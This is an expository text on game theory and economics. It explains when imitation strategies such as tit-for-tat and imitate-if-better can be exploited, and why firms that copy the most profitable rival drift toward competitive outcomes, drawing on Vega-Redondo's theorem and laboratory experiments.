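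Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2012) proved, in the published version of *Unbeatable imitation*, that an opponent can exploit imitate-if-better without limit in a symmetric two-player game with finitely many actions if and only if there is a set of actions in which each one loses to another in the set. Every time she gets ahead, the imitator switches to the action that has just beaten him. If she could do this forever, he would eventually have to return to an action he had left, and the actions in between would form a rock-paper-scissors cycle.

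This condition is weaker than having scores, so imitate-if-better is safe in some games where tit-for-tat is not. Duersch and colleagues' 2014 paper gives an example with three actions. The table shows the row player's lead:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **B** | −1 | 0 | −10 |
| **C** | 1 | 10 | 0 |

C beats A by 1, A beats B by 1, and C beats B by 10. If each margin were the difference between two actions' fixed scores, C would beat B by only 2. Against tit-for-tat, the opponent repeats A, B, C. She loses 1 when she plays B against A, wins 10 with C against B, and loses 1 with A against C, so she gains 8 per cycle indefinitely. An imitate-if-better player who has reached C stays there, because C beats both other actions. The tit-for-tat player copies her move from C back to A, although A has just lost.

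The two-firm market in which buyers spend 120 is another such game. Producing 2 against 1 gives a lead of 30, and producing 3 against 2 gives a lead of 14. Producing 3 against 1 gives a lead of 40, which is less than the sum of those two leads, 44. An opponent who repeats 1, 2, 3 against a tit-for-tat firm therefore gains 30 and 14 and then loses 40, for a net gain of 4 every three rounds. If she repeats 0.1, 0.4, 1.5, 6, she gains about 97 every four rounds.

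An imitate-if-better firm does not have this problem, because the firm with the larger quantity always earns more, unless both produce 6. The imitator therefore never lowers his quantity. If he starts at 0.1 and she leads him up to 6 in many tiny steps, her total lead approaches about 187, and no other plan does better. He is not essentially unbeatable, because this is more than the largest one-round lead, about 91, but her total lead is limited. The 2010 paper proves that such a limit exists in a contest where two people bid for a prize and each wins with a probability proportional to her bid. The payoffs there have the same form as the profits in this market.

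The guarantee for imitate-if-better also depends on what the imitator does after a tie. Suppose two firms sell identical goods, all buyers go to the cheaper one, and the imitator's price equals his cost. If his opponent charges more, she sells nothing and both earn zero. An imitate-if-better player then keeps his price, but a player who also copies after ties raises his price to hers. She can then undercut him round after round until the price is back at cost, then repeat the cycle.

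Small random shocks to payoffs can also break ties, which can let an opponent keep gaining on an imitator. *Beatable Imitation in Symmetric Games with Perturbed Payoffs* (Tsakas, 2014) gives an example with actions L, M and H. H beats L by 2, and all other pairs tie, so an opponent can win 2 from an imitate-if-better player only once, after which he stays on H. Tsakas then adds tiny random shocks to the payoffs, so that M narrowly beats H one time in three and L narrowly beats M two times in three. The opponent plays M until the imitator copies it, then L until he copies that, and then H to win 2 again. Each cycle takes 5.5 rounds on average and the small gains and losses cancel, so she gains about 0.36 per round. This holds however small the shocks are, because the imitator reacts to who earned more and ignores by how much. The same flaw made imitate-if-better follow lucky risk-takers in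 Schlag's model. If different actions never tie, sufficiently small shocks make no difference, because they cannot change who earns more.

### Leading a player who does not copy

A player who chooses best responses can be much easier to exploit than one who copies. Suppose two firms face a price of 100 minus their total quantity, and each unit costs 10 to produce. The best response to a quantity r is then (90 − r)/2, and in the Nash outcome both firms produce 30 and earn 900. An opponent who knows that the other firm adapts to her can produce 45 in every round. The other firm's best response is 22.5, which brings the price to 32.5, so she earns 1,012.5 per round and the other firm about 506. Economists call her the Stackelberg leader and the other firm the follower. Duersch and colleagues point out that rules based on predicting the opponent and responding optimally can be exploited this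 way in every game where the leader earns more than the follower.

This market is an exact potential game, so she cannot do the same to an imitator. If he plays tit-for-tat, her best plan in a long game is to produce 22.5, her half of the cartel quantity, and both firms then earn 1,012.5. She earns the same as she would against a best responder, but the imitator earns twice what the best responder would. In larger markets that mix the two types, imitators also earn more on average than best responders.

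### Zero-determinant strategies

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described zero-determinant strategies, which let one player fix a relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. Tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma is one of these strategies.

In such a strategy, the player assigns a number to each of his own actions and picks a quantity to control, such as his opponent's lead. After each round, he chooses his next action so that the expected change in his number equals that round's value of the quantity. Over many rounds, the quantity adds up to the total change in his number. Since the number can only move between its lowest and highest values, the total stays within fixed limits, and the quantity averages zero in the long run.

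For tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating has the number 0 and defecting has the number 5. If the opponent defects while the tit-for-tat player cooperates, her lead grows by 5, and he copies her, so his number rises from 0 to 5. If she cooperates while he defects, her lead shrinks by 5, and his number falls back to 0. If both make the same move, neither her lead nor his number changes. Her total lead therefore equals the number for his next move minus the number for his first. It can never exceed 5, so in a long game both earn almost the same on average.

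Ueda (2021), in *Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as a Zero-Determinant Strategy*, showed that in symmetric two-player games tit-for-tat is a zero-determinant strategy if and only if the game is an exact potential game. Tit-for-tat is essentially unbeatable under the same condition.

Other strategies in the family control something else. An "equaliser" fixes the opponent's average payoff. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player can hold his opponent to an average of 2 by cooperating with these probabilities:

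| Last round | Chance that he cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2/3 |
| He cooperated, she defected | 0 |
| He defected, she cooperated | 2/3 |
| Both defected | 1/3 |

If she always defects, he ends up cooperating a quarter of the time, and she averages ¼ × 5 + ¾ × 1 = 2. If she always cooperates, he cooperates two thirds of the time, and she averages ⅔ × 3 = 2.

Earlier proofs for repeated games without discounting assumed that the frequency of each outcome converges in the long run. An opponent can prevent that, for example by alternating between cooperation and defection in blocks, each three times as long as the last. Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, proved that the limits still hold, after any number of rounds. In the equaliser example, the opponent's expected total after n rounds is always within 3 of 2n.

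Tit-for-tat's ability to keep the players' average payoffs equal depends on a stable game and accurate observation. According to *On the existence of fair zero-determinant strategies in the periodic prisoner's dilemma* (2026), when payoffs alternate from round to round, tit-for-tat equalises the averages only if the payoffs meet an extra condition. If a lone defector earns 5 more than the other player in odd rounds and 10 more in even rounds, an opponent who defects only in even rounds gains 10 each time, while the tit-for-tat player's retaliation in the next round recovers only 5. Tit-for-tat also generally fails to equalise payoffs when players sometimes misperceive each other's actions.

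### More than two players

With three firms, two can cooperate against the imitator. The 2010 paper gives an example in the market where the price is 100 minus the total quantity. In one round, the imitator produces nothing and his opponents produce 22.5 each, earning 1,012.5 each. In the next round, he copies them and produces 22.5, while one opponent produces 68 and the other nothing. This pushes the price down to 9.5, just below cost. Both firms that produced lose money, so the idle firm has the highest profit, and the imitator copies it by producing nothing in the following round. The opponents then return to 22.5 each and repeat the cycle, taking turns at producing 68. Over four rounds, each of them earns almost 2,000 and the imitator loses about 22.

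In *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies*, Ueda looked for games with many players in which no opponent can get ahead of a player who copies others. A game is unexploitable if every set of actions contains one whose user earns at least as much as every other player whenever all players choose from that set. Ueda proved that in any such game with finitely many actions, a player who uses imitate-if-better has a long-run average payoff at least as high as anyone else's.

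The simplest example is a public goods game. Each player can contribute a fixed amount, the total is multiplied by a number greater than 1 but smaller than the number of players, and everyone gets an equal share. Players who do not contribute always earn more than those who do, by exactly that fixed amount. An imitate-if-better player who starts by contributing therefore continues until somebody else fails to contribute, and then never contributes again. There is also an unbeatable zero-determinant strategy, which is to contribute if and only if everyone else contributed in the previous round. Like tit-for-tat, this strategy lets a player return to cooperation.

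For two players, Duersch and colleagues' condition is necessary and sufficient. For more players, Ueda showed that imitate-if-better can lose in an exploitable game if different actions never tie. The case with ties remains open.

### Copying a counterpart

The guarantee nearly disappears when an imitator copies a counterpart instead of a rival. In the juice example, suppose Alice and Bob produce the same quantity, but her rival produces more than his. She earns less than Bob every round, and copying him cannot close the gap because she already produces as much as he does.

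Ueda proved in 2025 that tit-for-tat and imitate-if-better are unbeatable against a counterpart if and only if the payoff of each action does not depend on what the other players do. Almost no real games meet this condition, though cases like a farmer copying a neighbour's wheat do. Ueda calls such games "almost nonsense situations", but notes that copying is still useful in them for someone who doesn't know the payoffs. Not losing to one's counterpart is also a different aim from reaching a good market outcome. In Cournot markets, copying counterparts leads firms towards the Nash outcome rather than the competitive one.

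The condition can be weaker if the copier sometimes explores. In Ueda's variant of imitate-if-better, a player who is behind usually copies her counterpart but sometimes picks an action at random. This protects her long-run average if some action guarantees the highest payoff in the game, whatever the others do, but it does not keep the total gap small. In one of his examples, a pure copier is stuck at −1 per round while her counterpart earns 1 with the same action. If the copier instead picks at random in 1% of the rounds in which she is behind, she finds an action that earns 1 after about 150 rounds on average, and by then she trails by about 300 in total. The Cournot market with spending of 120 has no action that guarantees the highest payoff, because a firm can earn the highest profit, about 109, only when its rival produces almost nothing.

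### Keeping level and earning well

A player who only wants to avoid falling behind has no need to copy. In a game with scores, he can always play the action with the highest score, and he will never be behind in any round. In the prisoner's dilemma this means always defecting, and in the market where the price is 100 minus the total quantity it means producing 45. But if both firms produce 45, the price equals the cost and neither earns anything. An imitator does no better against a stubborn opponent. Over 100 rounds against someone who always defects, a tit-for-tat player who starts by cooperating gets 99 and his opponent gets 104. Both average about 1 a round, when they could have had 3 by cooperating.

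In an exact potential game, an opponent's total lead over a tit-for-tat player has a fixed limit, so in a long game their average payoffs are almost the same. She can raise her own average only by raising the joint payoff, so if she is patient and knows that he will match her, she does best to choose what is best for both of them. She has no such incentive against a player who always defects, and against an equaliser her average is the same whatever she does.

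With a small qualification, the argument also works in the market where buyers spend 120. If the other firm matches her quantity x, each firm earns 70 − 10x from the next round on.

| Her quantity | Her profit if the other firm stays at 3 | Her profit once the other firm matches her |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 | 69 |
| 1 | 30 | 60 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 |
| 6 | 30 | 10 |

Her best choice is 3 if she expects the other firm to stay at 3, but her best constant quantity is 0.1 if she expects it to match her. If both firms are producing 3 and she cuts her quantity to 0.1, she earns 13 in the first round while the tit-for-tat firm earns 96, and then both earn 69 in every later round. After two rounds she has earned 82, more than the 80 she would have earned by staying at 3, but buyers are much worse off.

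Once both firms produce 0.1, she could raise her quantity to about 1 and earn 109 for one round. If she then returns to 0.1, she earns about 20 while the other firm is still producing 1, so the two rounds bring her 129 instead of 138. The raise pays only if she thinks the chance of another round is below about 82%. However, this market is not an exact potential game, and she can average 69.7, slightly more than the cartel profit, by repeating the quantities 0.1, 0.3, 0.9. This reduces the tit-for-tat firm's average to 61.7, which is still far more than the 40 it would earn in the Nash outcome.

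The opponent does not have to work this out in advance. Ueda notes that when a strategy makes the two players' payoffs rise and fall together, an opponent who learns to earn more also raises the other player's payoff. But she needs to stick with an action long enough to see how the other player responds, because a cut in quantity looks like a mistake in the first round.

An imitate-if-better player gives his opponent much less room to improve the outcome. If both firms in this market produce 3 and she cuts her quantity, she earns less than he does, so he does not follow, and the best she can do is stay at 3 and earn 40. If both start at 0.1, raising her quantity to 0.2 earns her an extra 19 once but costs her 1 in every later round, because he copies the increase and she cannot get him to reverse it. She gains from the increase only if fewer than 19 rounds follow.

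## Why can copying the most profitable rival lower everyone's profit?

An imitator may match an opponent's profit and still earn very little, and this becomes a serious problem when everybody imitates. Suppose both firms in the market where buyers spend 120 copy whichever firm earns more. Each produces 3, the Nash quantity, and earns 40. Firm A then tries producing 4, perhaps by mistake.

| Step | A's quantity | B's quantity | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
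|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| A tries 4 | 4 | 3 | 17.1 | 38.6 | 31.4 |
| B copies A | 4 | 4 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| A tries 5 | 5 | 4 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 23.3 |
| B copies A | 5 | 5 | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| A tries 6 | 6 | 5 | 10.9 | 15.5 | 14.5 |
| B copies A | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Each of A's experiments lowers A's profit but lowers B's by more, so A earns more than B and B copies it. After three experiments, both firms are at the competitive outcome and each has lost three quarters of its profit.

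Both firms sell at the same price and have the same unit cost, so whenever the price exceeds that cost, the firm that sells more earns more. B correctly observes that an output of 4 earned more than an output of 3, but overlooks that raising its own output will lower the price again for both firms.

Imitation does not reverse this process. If A cuts its quantity from 6 to 3, the price rises to 13.3 and A's profit doubles to 20. But B still produces 6 and now earns 30, so B has no reason to copy A. A sees that 6 earned more than 3 and goes back to 6, even though its cut had raised both firms' profits.

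Proportional imitation protects people from copying lucky winners but does not solve the problem. When A earns 38.6 and B earns 31.4, B has only about a 7% chance of copying A, but A stays at 4 because it is ahead, so B eventually copies it. According to Friedman and colleagues, proportional imitation and several other payoff-based rules lead to the competitive outcome in the long run.

### Vega-Redondo's theorem

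In the two-firm market, quantities stop at 6 because the game allows nothing higher. *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Vega-Redondo, 1997) proved that copying leads to the competitive outcome even if firms can produce more than 6. Most later work on imitation in markets builds on this paper.

Suppose there is no ceiling in the market where the price is 100 minus the total quantity, each unit costs 10 and the competitive quantity for two firms is 45 each. If both firms produce 50, the price is zero and each loses 500. If one of them then cuts to 45, it loses 225 and the other loses 250, so the other copies the cut. Copying lowers output when the price is below cost, because the smaller firm loses less, and raises output when the price is above cost, because the larger firm earns more.

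At 45 each, a firm that changes its quantity alone falls behind whichever way it moves:

| One firm's new quantity | Price | Its profit | Profit of the firm that stays at 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | 200 | 225 |
| 45 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 5 | −250 | −225 |

The argument also holds when unit costs rise with output. The competitive quantity is by definition the one that earns the most at the competitive price. If some firms produce more, the price falls, which hurts them more than the others because they sell more units. If some firms produce less, the price rises, which helps the others more because they sell more units. Either way, the firms that stay at the competitive quantity earn more than those that leave it.

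The theorem covers any fixed number of firms that make the same product at the same costs, in a market where price falls as total quantity rises. The firms choose from a finite list of quantities that includes the competitive one. After each round, every firm sees all the quantities and profits. Some firms then get a chance to revise their output, and they copy the quantity that earned the highest profit. Occasionally, a firm instead picks at random from the whole list. Vega-Redondo proved that as these random choices become ever rarer, the share of time in which all firms produce the competitive quantity approaches 100%.

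This outcome depends on the assumptions that firms look back only one round and never change their rule. In *Cournot versus Walras in Dynamic Oligopolies with Memory*, Alós-Ferrer (2001) found that firms with longer memories can settle anywhere between the Nash and competitive quantities. Ding and colleagues found that firms that can switch to best responses may settle at the Nash quantity.

### Counting mistakes

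The competitive outcome is therefore the only stochastically stable state. The proof has the same structure as the one for the shared project, where 60 people could join or work alone.

If firms never make mistakes and all produce the same quantity, they keep producing it forever, because there is nothing different to copy. This is true of the cartel, Nash and competitive quantities and of every other quantity on the list. If the firms produce different quantities, they soon all copy the same one. Without mistakes, therefore, where a market ends up depends on where it starts.

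A mistake by one firm is enough to move the firms from any other resting point to the competitive quantity, because a single firm that picks that quantity earns more than all the others. Moving them away from it takes at least two simultaneous mistakes, because a single firm that deviates earns less than the others.

Even with more than two firms, two mistakes in the same round can be enough to move firms away from the competitive quantity. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output, and three firms each produce the competitive quantity of 30. If one firm alone cuts its output to 20, it earns less than the others. But if another firm raises its output to 45 in the same round, the price falls to 5, which is below cost. All three firms lose money, and the firm producing 20 loses the least, so the others copy it.

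Alós-Ferrer and Ania (2002), in *The Evolutionary Logic of Feeling Small*, complete the proof with a test by the economist Glenn Ellison. By this test, a state is the only stochastically stable one if leaving it takes more mistakes than reaching it from any other state. Here, leaving the state takes at least two mistakes and reaching it takes one.

Suppose the two firms in the market with spending of 120 can produce 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. Both revise in every round, and each has some chance of making a mistake and picking one of the six quantities at random. Since the larger firm always earns more profit, both firms aim to produce the larger quantity from the last round. They start aiming for 6 as soon as either picks it by mistake, and they stop only if both make a mistake in the same round and neither picks 6.

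| Chance of a mistake, per firm and round | Average rounds until the firms aim for 6 | Average rounds until they stop | Share of time they aim for 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 144 | 83% |
| 1% | 300 | 14,400 | 98% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 1,440,000 | 99.8% |

When mistakes become ten times rarer, it takes ten times as long to reach 6 but a hundred times as long to leave it.

A common complaint about stochastic stability is that the predicted state may take too long to arrive. In the project example, changing the convention required at least 24 simultaneous mistakes, which could not be expected within a lifetime if mistakes are rare. Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, points out that convergence is much faster here, because one suitable mistake is enough, regardless of the number of firms.

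### Spite in small populations

A firm that raises its output from 3 to 4 lowers its own profit by 1.4 and its rival's by 8.6. Biologists call behaviour "spiteful" if it harms the one who does it but harms others more. Firms in this market can behave this way without feeling any spite, just by copying whichever firm earns the most.

Mark Schaffer had worked out the logic some years before Vega-Redondo. The economist Milton Friedman had argued that economists can treat firms as profit-maximisers because firms that fail to maximise profit go out of business. *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (Schaffer, 1989) showed that this is not generally true when firms are large enough to affect the price. A firm that gives up some profit lowers its own chance of survival, but if it lowers its competitors' chances even more, it is still more likely to survive than they are.

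The explanation uses a modified version of evolutionary stability, a standard idea in biology. An action is evolutionarily stable if, once everybody uses it, a few "mutants" who do something else cannot spread. Biologists usually assume a very large population, in which one mutant has almost no effect on everybody else and can spread only by doing well itself. A stable action is therefore also a Nash equilibrium. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the definition to small populations, where an action is stable if a single mutant never earns more than the others do when it is present.

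In the two-firm market, a mutant that produces 4 faces a rival that produces 3, while the rival faces a firm that produces 4. The mutant's profit falls from 40 to 38.6, so it fails the Nash test, which compares its profit with what it earned before. But the rival now earns only 31.4, so the mutant passes Schaffer's test, which compares the two firms' current profits. The Nash quantity of 3 is therefore not stable in Schaffer's sense, and the only quantity that is stable is 6.

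A stable action in a small population is the one that maximises relative payoff when everyone else uses it. This links the theorem to the scores that protect a single imitator. In the market where the price is 100 minus the total quantity, the quantity with the highest score is 45, and a market with two imitators also ends up at that quantity.

Spite has the largest effect when there are few firms. If n firms share the market with total spending of 120, each earns 10 + 120/n² at the Nash outcome and 10 at the competitive one. Imitation therefore lowers each firm's profit by 30 when there are two firms, but by only 1.2 when there are ten. Economists usually justify the assumption that firms take the price as given by saying that each firm is too small to affect it. In Vega-Redondo's model, even two firms end up behaving as if they were too small to affect the price, because each is big enough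 to hurt the other. Alós-Ferrer and Ania call this "feeling small".

### Fishing grounds, contests and joint work

The proof uses only two features of a market. Each firm's profit depends only on its own quantity and the total quantity, and a larger total makes extra output less attractive. Games in which each player's payoff depends only on her own action and a total of everyone's actions are called aggregative games. Schipper, and also Alós-Ferrer and Ania, extend the theorem to all aggregative games in which the players have the same roles and payoffs and the second feature holds. Stated exactly, the second feature is that if a player prefers the higher of two actions at some total, she also prefers it at any lower total.

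In such games, imitators end up at the outcome where each player's choice is best for her if she treats the total as fixed. For firms, this means treating the price as fixed, which gives the competitive outcome. The theorem requires exactly one such outcome.

Suppose, for example, that four people fish in the same lake. Each has 40 working hours a week and can earn 10 an hour elsewhere. An hour of fishing brings in fish worth 110 minus the total number of hours all four spend on the lake.

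| | Hours each spends on the lake | Value of the whole catch | Weekly income of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the four | 12.5 | 3,000 | 1,025 |
| Nash | 20 | 2,400 | 800 |
| Everybody imitates the best | 25 | 1,000 | 400 |

Suppose one of them moves from the Nash outcome to 25 hours. Her income falls from 800 to 775, but the others' falls to 700, so they copy her. Once they all spend 25 hours on the lake, an hour there brings in 10, the same as an hour elsewhere. Each earns 400, as she would if the lake did not exist. If one of them then cuts back to 20 hours, she earns 500 and the others 525, so nobody copies her.

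The usual "tragedy of the commons" is the Nash outcome, in which people ignore the harm they do to others. Imitators do worse because they also ignore the harm their extra hours do to themselves. In the Cournot market, buyers gain when the firms lose. But on the lake, the fishers work twice as many hours as would be best for them and catch a third as much, so people who eat the fish lose too.

Contests have the same structure. Suppose two firms lobby for a contract worth 100, and each firm's chance of winning is its spending raised to the power 0.8, divided by the sum of that figure for both firms. At the Nash outcome, each spends 20 and gains 30 on average. Imitators end up spending 40 each and gain 10 on average, because they spend twice as much for the same prize. Alós-Ferrer and Ania suggest that this can still be seen as efficient, because the firms together spend no more than the prize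 is worth.

A more surprising case is joint work in which the result depends on whoever works least. Suppose each member of a team gains 2 for every hour worked by the member who works least, and loses 1 for every hour of their own work. If everybody works 10 hours, each has a net gain of 10. Nobody wants to work less, because that would reduce the result, or more, because that would add nothing to it. Everybody working 10 hours is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and so is everybody working any other equal number of hours.

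Now suppose one member works only 5 hours. The result falls to 5 hours' worth, so everyone gets 10. She paid 5 and gains 5, while the others paid 10 and gain nothing, so they copy her. The same thing can happen again at 5 hours, until the team does no work at all. If one person then starts working again, she pays for her hours and gets nothing, so nobody copies her. Best responders, unlike imitators, would have stayed at 10 hours as long as mistakes were rare enough.

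The theorem does not extend to every game with a total. In some games, a player's own effort becomes more worthwhile when others are more active. For example, people looking for trading partners find them more easily if others are looking too. Any action that is stable in Schaffer's sense in such a game is best when the total is treated as fixed, but Alós-Ferrer and Ania show that a stable action may not exist.

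### A firm with a small cost advantage

All these results assume that the players are identical. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2008) showed in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* that the theorem fails if one firm has even slightly lower fixed costs than the others. Fixed costs do not depend on how much a firm produces, so they do not affect its best response or the competitive quantity. But they do affect which firm earns the most, and therefore which firm the others copy.

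Suppose that firm A in the two-firm market receives an extra 1 per round from outside, and that both firms produce 6. If A cuts its quantity to 5, it earns 15.55 and B earns 15.45. Without the extra 1, A would have earned less than B, and B would not have copied the cut. Now B copies it, and both produce 5. B cannot tell that A earned more because of the extra 1 and not because of its quantity.

A cannot lead B down much further in one step. If A cuts from 5 to 4, it earns 24.3 and B earns 26.7, so B stays at 5. But A's smaller cuts still work, since they put it behind by less than the extra 1 makes up for. How far down a series of small cuts can take the two firms depends on the smallest cut that is possible:

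| Smallest possible change in quantity | Lowest quantity that A can lead both firms to |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 (the Nash quantity) |
| 0.01 | 0.55 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 (the cartel quantity) |

Each cut takes only one mistake, and so does each move back up. The proof of Vega-Redondo's theorem required that leaving the competitive quantity take more mistakes than reaching it, which is no longer true. Apesteguia and colleagues prove that, however small the difference in fixed costs, every state in which all firms produce the same quantity is stochastically stable if the possible quantities are close enough together.

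"Stochastically stable" here means only that the firms spend some share of their time at each of these quantities, and that share can be tiny. To get from 6 to 0.1, A has to make a long series of small cuts, and a single large mistake upwards can undo them all. Apesteguia and colleagues therefore simulated three-firm markets over 60 rounds, with firms making mistakes 10% or 20% of the time. Giving one firm an advantage raised average profits by about 38% and 35% respectively, not counting the advantage itself, so the effect also appears when mistakes are common.

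The outcome depends heavily on whom the firms copy. Apesteguia and colleagues cite an earlier result by Yasuhito Tanaka, who assumed that firms have different marginal costs but copy only firms with the same costs as their own. In that case, each firm's marginal cost still ends up equal to the price.

They then tested the prediction on 45 students at University College London, who played in fixed groups of three for 60 rounds. The price was 120 minus the group's total quantity, production cost nothing, and each student could choose one of 40 quantities between 20 and 40. The cartel quantity was 20 per student, the Nash quantity was 30, and the competitive quantity was 40. The price is zero when all three students choose 40.

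To give imitation the best chance, the experimenters did not tell the students that this was a market. The choices were labelled 1 to 40. The students knew only that their points depended on their own choice and those of the other two, by a rule that never changed. After each round, they saw what all three had chosen and earned.

Seven groups were symmetric. In the other eight, one student got a bonus of 50 points per round, and nobody in the group was told about it. The bonus is small compared with the 900 each student earns at the Nash outcome, but it is all that anybody earns at the competitive outcome. According to the theory, the symmetric groups should end up at a shared quantity of 40, while the groups with a bonus should spend some time at every shared quantity above 20 and earn more.

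| | Average quantity | Most common quantity | Profit compared with the Nash outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric groups | 34.1 | 40 | 39.8% lower |
| Groups with a bonus (bonus not counted) | 34.7 | 40 | 42.2% lower |

The bonus made no significant difference. With only seven groups in one condition and eight in the other, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but the simulations had predicted that the bonus would raise profits by more than a third, and groups with the bonus earned about 4% less than groups without it.

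Apesteguia and colleagues conclude that the competitive outcome predicts behaviour well even though it is theoretically fragile. The averages only partly support this, since 34 is closer to the Nash quantity of 30 than to the competitive quantity of 40. But nobody could choose more than 40, so any experimenting or confusion would lower the average. Students who chose at random would have averaged about 30 and earned only about 5% less than at the Nash outcome, so the groups were clearly competing harder than random choice or Nash play would imply.

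It is less clear that they did so by copying. If students imitated the best and made mistakes now and then, the bonus should have mattered. Apesteguia and colleagues suggest that the students may instead have been trying to earn more than the others in their group. A fixed bonus adds the same amount to a student's lead whatever she chooses, so it gives her no reason to change her choice if she wants to maximise that lead. If all three think this way, they end up at 40 with or without the bonus. In the version published two years later, Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) instead propose a mix of imitation and other kinds of learning, and report that it fits the students' behaviour fairly well.

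## Does it matter whom a player copies, how far back they look and whether they can change rules?

The firms in Vega-Redondo's model watch only their rivals, look back only one round and never change the rule they use to choose a quantity. Changing any of these assumptions can move the market away from the competitive outcome.

### Copying firms in other markets

Suppose there are many identical markets, each with a first firm, a second firm and buyers who spend 120. First firms copy the most profitable first firm, and second firms copy the most profitable second firm. All of them produce the competitive quantity of 6 and earn 10. One first firm then cuts its output to 2.5 by mistake. Its profit rises to 20.3 and its rival's to 34.7.

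If this firm compared itself with its rival, it would go back to 6. But the other first firms still earn only 10, so they copy the cut. Two more mistakes bring every market to the Nash outcome:

| Step | First firms produce | Second firms produce | First firms earn | Second firms earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| One first firm tries 2.5 and the others copy it | 2.5 | 6 | 20.3 | 34.7 |
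| One second firm tries 3 and the others copy it | 2.5 | 3 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| One first firm tries 3 and the others copy it | 3 | 3 | 40 | 40 |

A firm that now tries 4 earns 38.6 while its counterparts earn 40, so it returns to 3.

A firm's counterparts are in the same situation as the firm, so their profits show what it would earn if it alone changed its quantity. The same comparison defines a Nash equilibrium. A rival's profit shows only which of the two firms earns more.

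In *Imitation*, Apesteguia and colleagues used the difference in whom players watch to explain why earlier models made different predictions. Schlag's approach predicted the Nash outcome in Cournot games and Vega-Redondo's predicted the competitive one, but the two differed both in whom players watched and in how readily they copied. Apesteguia and colleagues proved that how readily players copy does not matter for a large class of rules, in which a player never copies an action that did worse than her own and always has some chance of copying the best one she saw. The only stochastically stable outcome is the competitive one if such players watch rivals and the Nash outcome if they watch counterparts.

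Some imitation rules fall outside this class. Under one of Schlag's rules, players who observe two others sometimes copy the one who did worse. Every shared quantity is stochastically stable under this rule, whomever the players watch.

If players see both rivals and counterparts, the outcome also depends on how they rate an action that earned different amounts in different places. Suppose three firms per market pay nothing to produce, and the price is 120 minus their total output. All produce the competitive quantity of 40, so the price is zero and nobody earns anything. One firm then cuts its output to 30. The price rises to 10, so it earns 300 and its two rivals earn 400 each. Each rival now sees that producing 40 earned 400 in its own market and nothing in the others. If the rival judges each quantity by its highest profit, 40 looks better than 30, so it keeps producing 40. If it judges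 by average profit, 40 rates only 200, so it copies the cut to 30.

Apesteguia and colleagues ran an experiment in this market with 162 people in Bonn. Participants chose among five actions, which stood for quantities of 20, 23, 30, 36 and 40. As in the London experiment, they did not know how their choices determined their earnings. They played in populations of nine for 60 rounds. Each person kept one of three roles throughout, and every round the computer formed new groups of three with one person from each role. After each round, a third of the participants saw what their rivals had done and earned, a third saw the same for their counterparts, and a third saw both.

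The table shows average profits in the last 30 rounds. In the simulations, players imitated the best 80% of the time and otherwise chose at random.

| Participants saw | Stable outcome in theory | Profit in simulations | Profit in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterparts | Nash (profit 900) | 855 | 805 |
| Both | Nash or more competitive | 591 | 691 |
| Rivals | Competitive (profit 0) | 205 | 605 |

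Profits did not differ significantly between the three conditions in the first round, but later they did, in the predicted order. The differences were much smaller than in the simulations, and people who watched their rivals stayed far from the competitive outcome. The result for counterparts is weak evidence of copying on its own, because people choosing at random would have earned about 855. The comparison between conditions is more convincing, because the conditions differed only in the information people had.

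Individual choices also suggest that people copied. They were more likely to switch to the best action they had seen when it had earned much more than their own, as in proportional imitation. They also copied more when they watched rivals than counterparts. This is odd because nobody had told them that all three roles had the same payoffs, so counterparts were safer to copy. Apesteguia and colleagues suggest that copying may be especially attractive when people compete directly with whoever is doing better.

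### Remembering last round's profits

When firms move from the Nash outcome to the competitive outcome by copying each other, they do not notice their own profits falling because they compare only profits from the latest round. Alós-Ferrer let firms remember at least one earlier round and copy the quantity that earned the highest profit they remember.

In the market with spending of 120, this stops the slide at its first step. When firm A tries 4 instead of 3, both firms remember that 3 recently earned 40. That is more than A earns with 4, so A goes back to 3.

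| Both firms produce | Each earns | Firm A tries | A earns | B earns | Quantity with the highest remembered profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 3 | 52 | 38 | 3 |
| 3 | 40 | 4 | 38.6 | 31.4 | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | 5 | 26.7 | 23.3 | 4 |
| 4 | 30 | 3 | 31.4 | 38.6 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 5 | 14.5 | 15.5 | 6 |

A new quantity is copied only if it earns more than the rival earns now and more than the firm earned before. Between the Nash and competitive quantities, no single change can do both. A firm that raises its output earns more than its rival but less than it did before, and a firm that cuts its output earns more than it did before but less than its rival. Below the Nash quantity, an increase can meet both conditions, so a single mistake is enough to move the firms to a higher quantity.

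Moving between quantities in the range from the Nash to the competitive one takes two simultaneous mistakes. If both firms produce 3 and one switches to 4 while the other switches to 2, the price stays at 20 and the firm producing 4 earns 50, so both firms then choose 4. If both produce 4 and both cut to 3 at once, they each earn 40 instead of 30 and stay at 3. Since moving up or down takes two mistakes, every quantity in the range is stochastically stable.

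With three or more firms, two mistakes cannot take the market directly to a lower quantity, but the market can get there indirectly. First, one firm raises its output from the competitive quantity while another stops producing. The price hardly changes, the larger firm earns the most, and the others copy it. All the firms now produce more than the competitive quantity, and a single firm that cuts its output far enough earns more than the others and more than it did before. The others can then copy that firm and settle on a quantity below the competitive one.

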